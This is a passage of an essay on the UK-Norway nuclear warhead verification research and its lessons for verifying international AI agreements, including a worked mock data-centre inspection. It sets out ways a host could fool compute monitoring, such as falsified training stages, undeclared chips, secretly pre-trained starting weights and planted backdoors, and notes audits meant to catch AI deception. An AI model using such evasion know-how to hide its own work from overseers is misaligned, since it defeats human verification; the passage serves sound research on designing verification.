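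Success in the game is modest evidence, particularly because Benz's co-authors included Allen, of AWE, and an official of the Norwegian radiation authority. It doesn't show how often the inspectors would have caught a determined cheat. Sweden's presence made the group a little more varied because Sweden was not yet in NATO, but it was a close partner of the other three countries, and none of the four were rivals.

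### Why the partners published less

The Initiative had published long accounts of its exercises and the complete design of its information barrier, whereas the four governments gave general briefings after LETTERPRESS. In April 2018 they said they were working on an evaluation report. An article by Benz and colleagues, published in June 2019, discusses the site, the technologies and the lessons, but gives only highlights. In October 2019, Plant noted that no detailed report was public.

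Plant suspects that the partners disagreed about how far to go. In 2016 Britain said the group would produce a "model verification protocol", but by 2018 the group was promising only "model verification strategies". A protocol would resemble the rules of a real treaty, and Plant thinks it would have appealed most to Norway and Sweden. He wonders whether Britain and the United States had become more comfortable with the vaguer "strategies".

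He may be right, but a change of one noun is weak evidence. The second statement came after the exercise, when the partners knew what they had managed to write. The change could also have more ordinary explanations. Four governments have to approve a joint report, and describing how to move and guard warheads at a real base is more sensitive than describing an invented plant.

### What Britain could do with the United States

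Britain's work with the United States over the same years went much further technically. The British government and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for American nuclear warheads, describe the first 15 years of that work in a joint report. A 1958 defence agreement lets the two countries exchange classified information about nuclear weapons, and the NPT places few restrictions on such exchanges between nuclear-weapon states.

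| | Britain and Norway | Britain and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Work began | 2007 | 2000 |
| Information exchanged | Unclassified only | Classified where necessary |
| Objects measured | Cobalt sources, plutonium samples | Warheads, their components, a mock-up with fissile material |
| Main exercise sites | Norwegian research buildings, a mock store at an AWE site | Working weapons plants at Burghfield and Pantex |

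The largest joint exercise took place at Burghfield in November 2011, after 18 months of preparation. American monitors followed the dismantlement of a realistic mock-up containing real fissile material and simulated explosives. The two sides surrounded the work with a "room within a room", a controlled boundary made of cameras, tamper-indicating panels, seals and radiation detectors. The Norwegian exercise of 2009 had attempted something similar, but its cameras were imaginary and its seals peeled off the walls. Plant describes the effect of the 2011 exercise on British thinking as very substantial.

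Norway's main disadvantage was that it could not test equipment on the warheads the equipment was meant to measure. A new information barrier might leak, and engineers find leaks by testing it. When Britain and the United States measured a real warhead, a leak did no harm because each country was already allowed to see the other's data. Britain could not risk a leak with Norwegians present. It could test a jointly designed barrier on a warhead without them and report the result, but Norway would then have to trust Britain's report, and the barrier is supposed to make such trust unnecessary.

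Norway also could not learn whether a method had given the right answer. In June 2005 British and American scientists met in California for "blind" measurements, called Rocky Ridge, of classified and unclassified American objects. They then received declarations like those a host might make, and agreed on whether the readings supported each one, contradicted it or were inconclusive. The organisers then told them what the objects were. A team that sees only the readings from a sealed container can agree on a wrong answer, and it cannot find out how often that happens with real weapon parts unless someone reveals what was inside.

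The problem is clearest in measuring mass. Plutonium absorbs many of its own gamma rays, so a ball of it emits fewer than the same amount rolled into a thin sheet. Software that estimates a minimum mass from gamma rays therefore relies on assumptions about the shape. The 2011 exercise showed that one American system depended crucially on such assumptions, and the two countries measured the same material again in 2013 and, in several different arrangements, in 2014. Norway cannot check whether the assumptions suit a British pit, because the pit's shape is secret. Adding a mass test to the Initiative's barrier would therefore have been difficult even if the two governments had agreed on a minimum mass.

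Access to buildings was another limit. Britain and the United States rehearsed a visit to Pantex in 2006 and concluded that they could not have allowed as much access if the visit had been unclassified. In a 2008 exercise at Burghfield, they used no information barrier. A physicist from an American weapons laboratory did the barrier's job by hand, a role Norway could not have given to one of its own scientists because it required clearance to see the readings.

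Sharing secrets still left some problems unsolved. In several measurement campaigns, no single technique could confirm all the declared attributes. The 2011 exercise also ran into the conflict between equipment certification and equipment authentication, so this conflict can arise even when both partners have nuclear weapons. After a workshop in 2014, support grew for having both sides develop equipment together, the idea from which Britain and Norway had started in 2007.

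The comparison suggests that a country like Norway can do much of the work on seals, software and procedures, but cannot independently establish how well an instrument performs on a real warhead. The National Nuclear Security Administration judged that verification involving states with and without nuclear weapons would be "exceptionally challenging" but feasible. This judgement is useful because it comes from people who had measured real warheads, although Norway cannot check all the evidence behind it.

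### Disarmament or diplomacy?

Plant, who had worked at AWE and helped present the information barrier to other governments, writes that the Initiative's achievements up to 2010 "do rather pale" beside Britain's collaboration with the United States. In his view, the partners spent those years learning to understand each other and made little serious technical progress, so the value of the work lay "in its nature rather than its content". He thinks the research became more substantial after 2010, though Britain was still doing far more work with the United States and disclosing far less about it.

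Plant's larger question is whether Britain had become the disarmament laboratory Margaret Beckett had wanted or "merely a laboratory for the diplomacy of disarmament". The two are hard to tell apart from outside, because a government that wants to disarm and one that only wants to seem to be disarming would both fund research and invite foreign partners. He therefore looks at what Britain spent and whom it involved.

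Britain spent about £2 million to £3 million a year on this research. Plant puts that at less than 0.01 per cent of government funding for the nuclear weapons programme, but this seems to be a slip. He gives the programme's cost as more than £40 billion over ten years, or about £4 billion a year, which makes the share roughly 0.05 to 0.08 per cent, still a tiny fraction. Britain also funded no independent academic research on the subject, whereas the United States was giving university groups around $5 million a year. The British research programme does not appear to have involved the military unit that already handles the country's arms control inspections.

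Plant recalls that the conversations between Britain and Norway "were not easy at all to begin with", and both countries faced scrutiny over whether they might breach Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By 2019 many people regarded such cooperation as unremarkable, or even as essential to verifying disarmament, which Plant counts as a success of the Initiative. On this view, the main result of the early exercises was to show that a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state could do this work together at all, and it is a mistake to judge them by their technical results.

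Later events give the reply some support. The United States began working with Norway and Sweden alongside the UK, and all four governments said openly that they were building on the Initiative's experience. The United States might have done so anyway, since its own officials and experts were also promoting wider cooperation by then, but the Initiative gave them an example to cite. The UK and Norway had also published the Initiative's precautions, which other governments could copy.

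This answers the complaint that the early work achieved little, but not the doubt about British intentions, because cooperation can become normal without any warhead leaving service. Plant proposes a better test of those intentions, whether Britain prepares its own weapons complex for inspectors. It could design new buildings with verification in mind, plan for inspections at its submarine base, and explain what kind of treaty its research is for. In 2009 the government had promised only to consider how a new warhead assembly facility "might help to facilitate" verification. Such preparations would take resources and be useful only if inspectors might come, so they would be much stronger evidence than another exercise. Plant suggests that Nordic governments use these preparations to decide how closely to work with Britain, to avoid giving it diplomatic cover.

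### No treaty and no verified warhead

No nuclear arms treaty has used the Initiative's information barrier or its inspection procedures. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, used radiation detectors only to confirm that a source was absent. If a host says that an object on a missile is not a warhead, inspectors can check that it gives off no neutrons. This is far easier than confirming a warhead and needs no information barrier, because a harmless object has no secret spectrum to hide.

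Britain did not use the methods on its own warheads either. Plant describes all British reductions up to 2019 as unverified. American scientists had measured warheads at AWE in 2001 as workers dismantled them, but this was research and did not confirm a reduction to anyone else.

Britain had understandably not joined a treaty. Plant thinks it would first want large cuts in Russian nuclear forces, and probably limits on Russian missile defences. But Britain could have invited inspectors without a treaty. When Plant wrote, it was planning to reduce its stockpile from 225 warheads to 180 by the mid-2020s. It could have asked Norwegians to seal and follow the containers from a few of the warheads being removed, without letting them measure anything. This would not have proved that the warheads were genuine, and it would have taken time and effort at the dismantlement facility. But it would have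 tested the chain of custody among staff who had real weapons to protect and other work to finish.

### The position in late 2026

That opportunity has narrowed. In March 2021 the British government abandoned its target of 180 warheads and set a ceiling of 260. It also stopped publishing how many warheads were operationally available and how many warheads and missiles its submarines carried. Plant had warned in 2019 that Britain might one day decide it needed a larger minimum deterrent. The higher ceiling does not show how many warheads Britain has built, but the reduced disclosure makes verification harder to begin, because inspectors check declarations. In June 2025 the government announced that it would buy aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs for NATO, which would give the air force a nuclear role for the first time since the WE177 bomb was retired.

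New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, years after its inspections had stopped. The Center for Global Security Research's *Annotated Bibliography* (2026) summarises the American position, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio set out that month, that China's growing arsenal had made two-country limits outdated and that future agreements must be multilateral and verifiable. Research on multilateral inspection could be useful for such an agreement, but the countries that would matter most are not taking part in the research. Britain held one technical exchange with China's nuclear weapons laboratory, in 2014, and Plant assumed in 2019 that there had been no others.

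Acheson (2025), in *Sintering Solidarity for a Nuclear Free World*, reports that the last preparatory meeting before the 2026 NPT Review Conference ended without recommendations. The Arms Control Association's *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* lists the five nuclear-weapon states' failure to negotiate on disarmament among the subjects in dispute at the meeting.

Britain and Norway have continued to make joint statements on how to make nuclear disarmament irreversible, a subject close to their research. The UK government's *First Preparatory Committee for the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference* contains a statement that Norway delivered for itself, Britain, Austria and Mexico. By 2025, when Norway delivered the *Joint Statement on the principle of Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, the group had grown to 30 countries, with Britain the only nuclear-weapon state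 among them.

The Review Conference was due to open in New York on 27 April 2026. Norway has addressed a Review Conference, apparently this one, on behalf of the Stockholm Initiative for Nuclear Disarmament, a group of non-nuclear-weapon states. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Delivers Joint Statement at NPT Meeting*, Japan delivered a statement on disarmament education at an NPT meeting in New York with the support of 115 nations and regions, and Britain newly joined the statement. Britain's support is welcome, but it requires little of the country and does not commit it to admitting inspectors.

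The practical work continues through the four-country partnership, as Plant had expected. He had doubted that the partners could afford to repeat an exercise like LETTERPRESS and thought they might only hold discussions around a table. American officials were more optimistic and planned many more exercises, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017). The outcome has fallen somewhere between these two predictions. The Norwegian Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority's *DSA Participates in Unique Nuclear Disarmament Collaboration* (2024) describes a recent exercise at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, which the partners had spent several years planning. About 40 people took part, in a facility that was no longer in daily use and stood in for a plant that makes and dismantles weapons. Norway sent staff from the same four organisations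 that had joined the Initiative in 2007.

The new element was continuous monitoring, which the players used to check that a plant was not secretly making or maintaining weapons. An inspector who visits twice a year sees the plant on only two days, and the host knows which ones. Continuous monitoring equipment can cover the rest of the year, but it also records the plant's ordinary work, so the host has more information to protect. The equipment also has to work reliably and retain the inspectors' trust for years.

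## 2023–2026: the Initiative as a precedent for AI verification

Since 2023, researchers have been working out how governments could check each other's compliance with an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). A few laboratories, mainly in the United States and China, build the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier AI. Most countries have no such laboratory, but they would still be exposed to accidents and misuse, and they might join an agreement to limit what those laboratories do.

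A government without a frontier AI laboratory would be in a position similar to Norway's. It would want good evidence that another government was keeping an agreement on AI, but that government would refuse to hand over its laboratories' training methods, security arrangements or model weights. Anyone who copies the weights, which are the numbers a system learns in training, can run the system.

### What AI researchers have taken from nuclear arms control

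*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews three types of agreement: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American–Soviet and American–Russian limits on weapons, and test bans. The strongest verification system of each type had no known major failure, although weaker earlier systems repeatedly missed secret nuclear facilities. Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, concludes that governments could manage the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on very large AI training runs if they prepare. They would need secure, affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing private data, and an initial inspection system whose gaps they could close later.

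The Initiative fits none of these types because it was research and did not verify a treaty. As a result, Baker's review barely covers the relationship that matters most to a country without an AI laboratory, in which it inspects a country that has one. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, and in the American and Russian treaties, two nuclear powers inspected each other.

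Nuclear test bans are the closest precedent. Countries without nuclear weapons receive data from a worldwide network of about 300 sensor stations, which detected all six of North Korea's known tests. But an underground explosion produces seismic waves that the testing state cannot block, while little about a data centre can be detected from outside except its heat and electricity use. These show that computers are running but not what they are computing, so inspectors would need to get an instrument inside to find out.

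Work published in 2026 draws on other parts of nuclear history. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) analyses 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the IAEA's methods one at a time, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) starts from the American–Soviet test-ban talks of 1963. Andersson Sundén and colleagues and Daley do not mention the Initiative, and neither does *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), an article on checking AI systems without exposing their secrets.

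AI researchers have nevertheless arrived at some of the Initiative's ideas, apparently independently. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think the two sides may have to design and build new verification hardware together, so that neither can hide a way around it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe "mutually vetted" devices for monitoring AI chips. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that joint development could increase trust in the result. It also warns that a partner might plant a backdoor, or that inspectors might learn about a data centre's security systems.

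In 2007, the Norwegian reviewers objected that countries excluded from developing a barrier might distrust it even if it worked. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) raises a similar concern that poorer countries could end up with AI verification infrastructure they "can use but cannot govern".

### Which of the Initiative's methods would carry over

Joint design would work well for AI verification too, provided the device is simple. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can confirm the full structure of a leading AI chip without destroying it, or prove that two such chips are identical. Taking apart a random sample of chips could still make cheating difficult for a host that had to alter many of them, but it offers little protection if one altered chip is enough. Engineers can reliably examine simpler chips with larger components. Harack and colleagues therefore see more promise in separate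 monitoring devices, which don't need the latest chips and which the parties could manufacture together. A country with good electronics engineers but no frontier AI laboratory could participate fully.

Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months of focused work to develop. The British and Norwegians needed about two years to build prototypes that recognised cobalt, and about five to reach a test on plutonium. More money would have helped, but even as allies the two governments also needed time to learn to work together, so several months looks optimistic for rivals.

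Harmless stand-ins should be more realistic for AI than cobalt was for warheads. Many developers have published the weights of capable models, and a few research groups have also published their training data and code. Inspectors could practise on these models using the same kinds of chip as a frontier laboratory. The main limitation would be scale, because Baker and colleagues are concerned with activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and a trial with a hundred chips would not reveal every problem that arises with thousands.

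Britain and Norway swapped roles so that the Norwegians would not learn what was sensitive from British refusals. An AI laboratory's refusals could be just as revealing. If its staff readily show visitors the cooling system but cover the network cables, the visitors learn where to look. A swap might also be more realistic for AI than it was in Norway, because some countries without a frontier laboratory have large data centres whose operators would be familiar with the host's role, whereas the Norwegian hosts had never run a weapons plant. But inspectors from a country with a frontier laboratory would still notice things that real inspectors might miss, so the partners in an AI exercise should follow the swap with an exercise in their real roles, as Britain and Norway did in 2010.

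A generic facility would also resemble a real one more closely, because data centres buy much of their equipment from the same few suppliers. Participants in an EastWest Institute discussion of the Initiative wanted to explore further the idea of a purpose-built dismantlement plant, which delegates at the London workshop had thought would probably be too expensive. Harack and colleagues propose a similar facility for AI, a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together, where they could run tests on secret data that neither side could read. This is more practical than the dismantlement plant, because a laboratory could send a copy of its data and carry on working. The data centre could be in a country without a laboratory, if the others trusted that country to keep it secure.

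An independent observer could do more in an AI exercise than VERTIC could in Norway, because universities and non-profit organisations employ many specialists in cryptography and computer security who could examine the device's software as well as watch how the teams behave. An observer funded by both governments would still have ties to them, as VERTIC did.

Agreeing on procedures before access may matter even more for AI, because "training run" is harder to define than "facility", the word that confused the two teams in 2010. The term might include failed attempts, later adjustments to the finished model, or the work of an older model that wrote some of the training material. Daley also asks how to count a run spread across several companies or countries.

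Daley recommends joint testing before governments settle their negotiating positions. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts as a precedent, because it spent two decades testing ideas that negotiators later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. This gives some support to Britain and Norway's decision to do the research before a treaty. But the Group already had established arms control institutions around it, and the Initiative has not led to a treaty.

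### An illustration: inspecting a mock data centre

In the following invented exercise, an agreement requires governments to declare large training runs and limits each to 4 × 10²² calculations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses similar limits as a proxy for danger because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough for more ambitious rules.

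The host sets up a mock data centre with 100 AI chips. It trains a public model with 7 billion weights on 800 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of published text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per weight per token:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

The run is therefore within the limit. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, the run takes just under ten days.

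The inspectors come from a country without a frontier AI laboratory, but its engineers helped design the monitoring device, which sits on the cables between the chips. The host saves a copy of the model at 200 points during training. Each time, the device records a cryptographic commitment, a short code that identifies the copy without revealing its contents. If the host later alters a copy, it will no longer match its code, so the inspectors can detect tampering, as the glitter on the seals allowed in 2009.

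After the run, the inspectors pick 20 of the 200 stages at random. The host loads the saved copies and training data for those stages onto a small set of computers that both sides have examined. These computers repeat the training and compare the results with the recorded codes and saved copies. The inspectors see a green or red light for each stage. Ten chips could repeat the 20 stages in about the time the original run took. If the host had falsified 10 stages, the inspectors would have about a 66 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If it had falsified 40, the chance would be about 99 per cent.

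These figures hold only if the check always detects a false stage. But AI chips can produce slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so the check has to tolerate small differences, and a cheat could try to stay within that tolerance. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool this kind of check as an unsolved problem.

The inspectors also need to know that the chips did no extra work. If the host's engineers secretly achieved 50 per cent of the chips' maximum speed instead of 40, they could do a quarter more training in the same ten days, bringing the total to 4.2 × 10²² calculations, over the limit. Inspectors from a country without a laboratory may not know what a skilled team can achieve, and laboratories have commercial reasons not to tell them. Norway would have had similar trouble measuring the mass of a British pit without knowing its shape.

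But because the model is public, the inspectors can open every record after the exercise and check whether the lights were right, which Norway could never do with a warhead. The organisers could also ask the host to cheat in some runs and count how often the inspectors noticed. The organisers of the 2009 exercise did not do this.

### Where the initialization problem returns

Even if every check worked perfectly and the host passed them all, it could have trained its most powerful model in another building. Torland could similarly have shown the inspectors a dummy and kept all ten Odins. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task, and suggest governments could use whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. A small country may have to rely on a larger ally's intelligence, which it cannot easily check.

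The problem can also arise within the declared training run. In machine learning, "initialization" means setting a model's weights before training begins, normally to random numbers. If the host instead starts with weights from a secret model, a short and apparently legal run could produce a system whose total training took far more than the permitted number of calculations.

This version of the problem is easier to solve than the nuclear one because inspectors can be involved from the start, whereas they cannot go back and observe the manufacture of a thirty-year-old bomb. Each side could contribute a random number, and the computers could generate the starting weights from both numbers. The host then could not secretly substitute a trained model.

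The solution has two weaknesses. It works only for new training runs, so inspectors would have to take the host's word for how it trained its existing models. The host could also use an undeclared model to write some of the training data, which would pass on part of what that model had learned. In the mock exercise, inspectors could look for this because the text is public, but a real laboratory would want to keep its data secret.

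### How the position differs from Norway's

Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave Norwegian inspectors a legal reason to avoid learning British secrets. No AI treaty puts a similar duty on countries without AI laboratories. Their governments might welcome the weights of a leading model and could use them immediately on suitable computers, whereas a stolen warhead design is of little use without plutonium.

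An AI agreement could include a promise, backed by penalties, not to seek or accept such information. Baker cites a 1998 IAEA statement that there had been no substantiated case of unauthorised disclosure of its inspection data since 1970. That is encouraging, but the agency was describing its own record, and figures on nuclear material are less tempting than model weights.

AI has no equivalent to Article I, which also gives the host more freedom. Britain could not relax its treaty obligations for a trusted partner, but a government and a laboratory could choose to give an ally's inspectors supervised access to a real model. Most limits on access would then be negotiable, as Heireng and Enger said of information kept secret only to protect national security.

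The two cases also differ in the expertise available. Norway had no warheads, but it had research reactors and radiation specialists. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A country without an AI laboratory could probably hire people to check the monitoring device, since that mainly takes knowledge of electronics and cryptography. It would have more trouble finding people who could judge whether a laboratory's explanation for an odd result was believable.

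Inspectors may also have to judge whether an AI system is dangerous, which is harder than testing for plutonium. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm, and that AI has no equivalent way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. This is a strong objection to agreements on how AI systems behave, but a weaker one to limits on chips and calculations, since chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.

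AI also changes much faster than warheads. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say AI capabilities evolve in cycles of 6 to 24 months. On that basis, the eight years between the Initiative's first meeting and its 2015 report would cover four to sixteen cycles. Daley wants AI partners to work in short cycles and revise their methods as they go.

The limit would also need revising. Weapons-grade plutonium has the same composition now as it did in 1970, but better training methods let developers build a more capable model with the same number of calculations. Daley adds that some systems gain new abilities when they spend longer reasoning about a question, without further training. The parties to an AI agreement would have to change the limit together. As with the threshold in the plutonium barrier, the inspectors should not be able to adjust it themselves.

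Rapid change could also help inspectors, because some training methods will be out of date within a few years, whereas warhead designs stay sensitive for decades. A host could agree to open its records after a delay, so that inspectors could check whether the earlier green lights had been correct. Harack and colleagues also suggest delaying verification to ease security concerns, though not as a way to check earlier results. The delay would have to be short enough that discovering a violation still mattered.

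### What countries without laboratories can do now

Some of the tools already exist. Harack describes a demonstration by the frontier AI company Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined. It showed how organisations could examine code together, run it on private data from more than one of them, and see the result without seeing each other's data.

The arrangement works like an information barrier, except that it protects both sides. The Norwegian inspectors had no secrets to protect, but someone inspecting an AI model might. For example, a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may contain dangerous information, and a laboratory that knew the questions could train its model to pass. The tester does not have to come from a country with an AI laboratory. Harack thinks the method could be used widely today for commercial models, but would not rely on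 the present technology to keep out a determined great power.

Governments have also begun to test models together. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which they renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its founding members include Australia, Kenya and Singapore, none of which has a frontier laboratory. In the network's first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes used a model whose weights Meta had already published. Such tests help institutes get comparable results from the same model, as any inspectorate would need to, but they are not inspections because no participant is trying to cheat.

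Inspectors could visit data centres now as well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic inspections as ready for use, though they take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. It also cites an assessment that the most demanding level of AI auditing, which is meant to catch active deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Outside evaluators can therefore learn a good deal from a cooperative laboratory, but their reports would be much weaker evidence about one that wanted to fool them.

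Several proposals give little role to countries without laboratories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China lead an executive council, and would support each country's independent efforts to check compliance. Other states might join the council if they had significant power or particular leverage over AI development. A small council could act quickly, but most countries would have to accept its conclusions without checking them.

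Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also treats verification as a matter for the United States and China. A nuclear precedent for this is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. It is useful for two rivals with similar knowledge but does not show how a country with much less knowledge could take part.

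Daley also uses an American–Chinese agreement as an example, but says a real one would depend on other states that host chips and cloud services. This could give some countries without laboratories more influence than Norway had. Britain could dismantle its warheads without Norway's help, whereas an AI agreement would have a serious gap if a country with large data centres stayed out. Such a country could ask to help design the monitoring devices in return for letting inspectors in.

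Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international organisation with its own inspectors. In their data, multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.9 per cent for two-country treaties. They call this a strong precedent, although multilateral treaties used other arrangements slightly more than half the time. They argue more convincingly that a large group of countries could not easily organise inspections of one another, and that a neutral body's findings would be harder to dismiss as political.

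The organisation would monitor data such as electricity use and chip exports, and unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection. Automatic triggers would help small countries in particular, because governments have been reluctant to demand inspections of a suspect with a powerful protector. But most members would still rely on inspectors and equipment supplied by others. They could reduce this reliance by contributing engineers to the design team and keeping copies of the device to examine at home.
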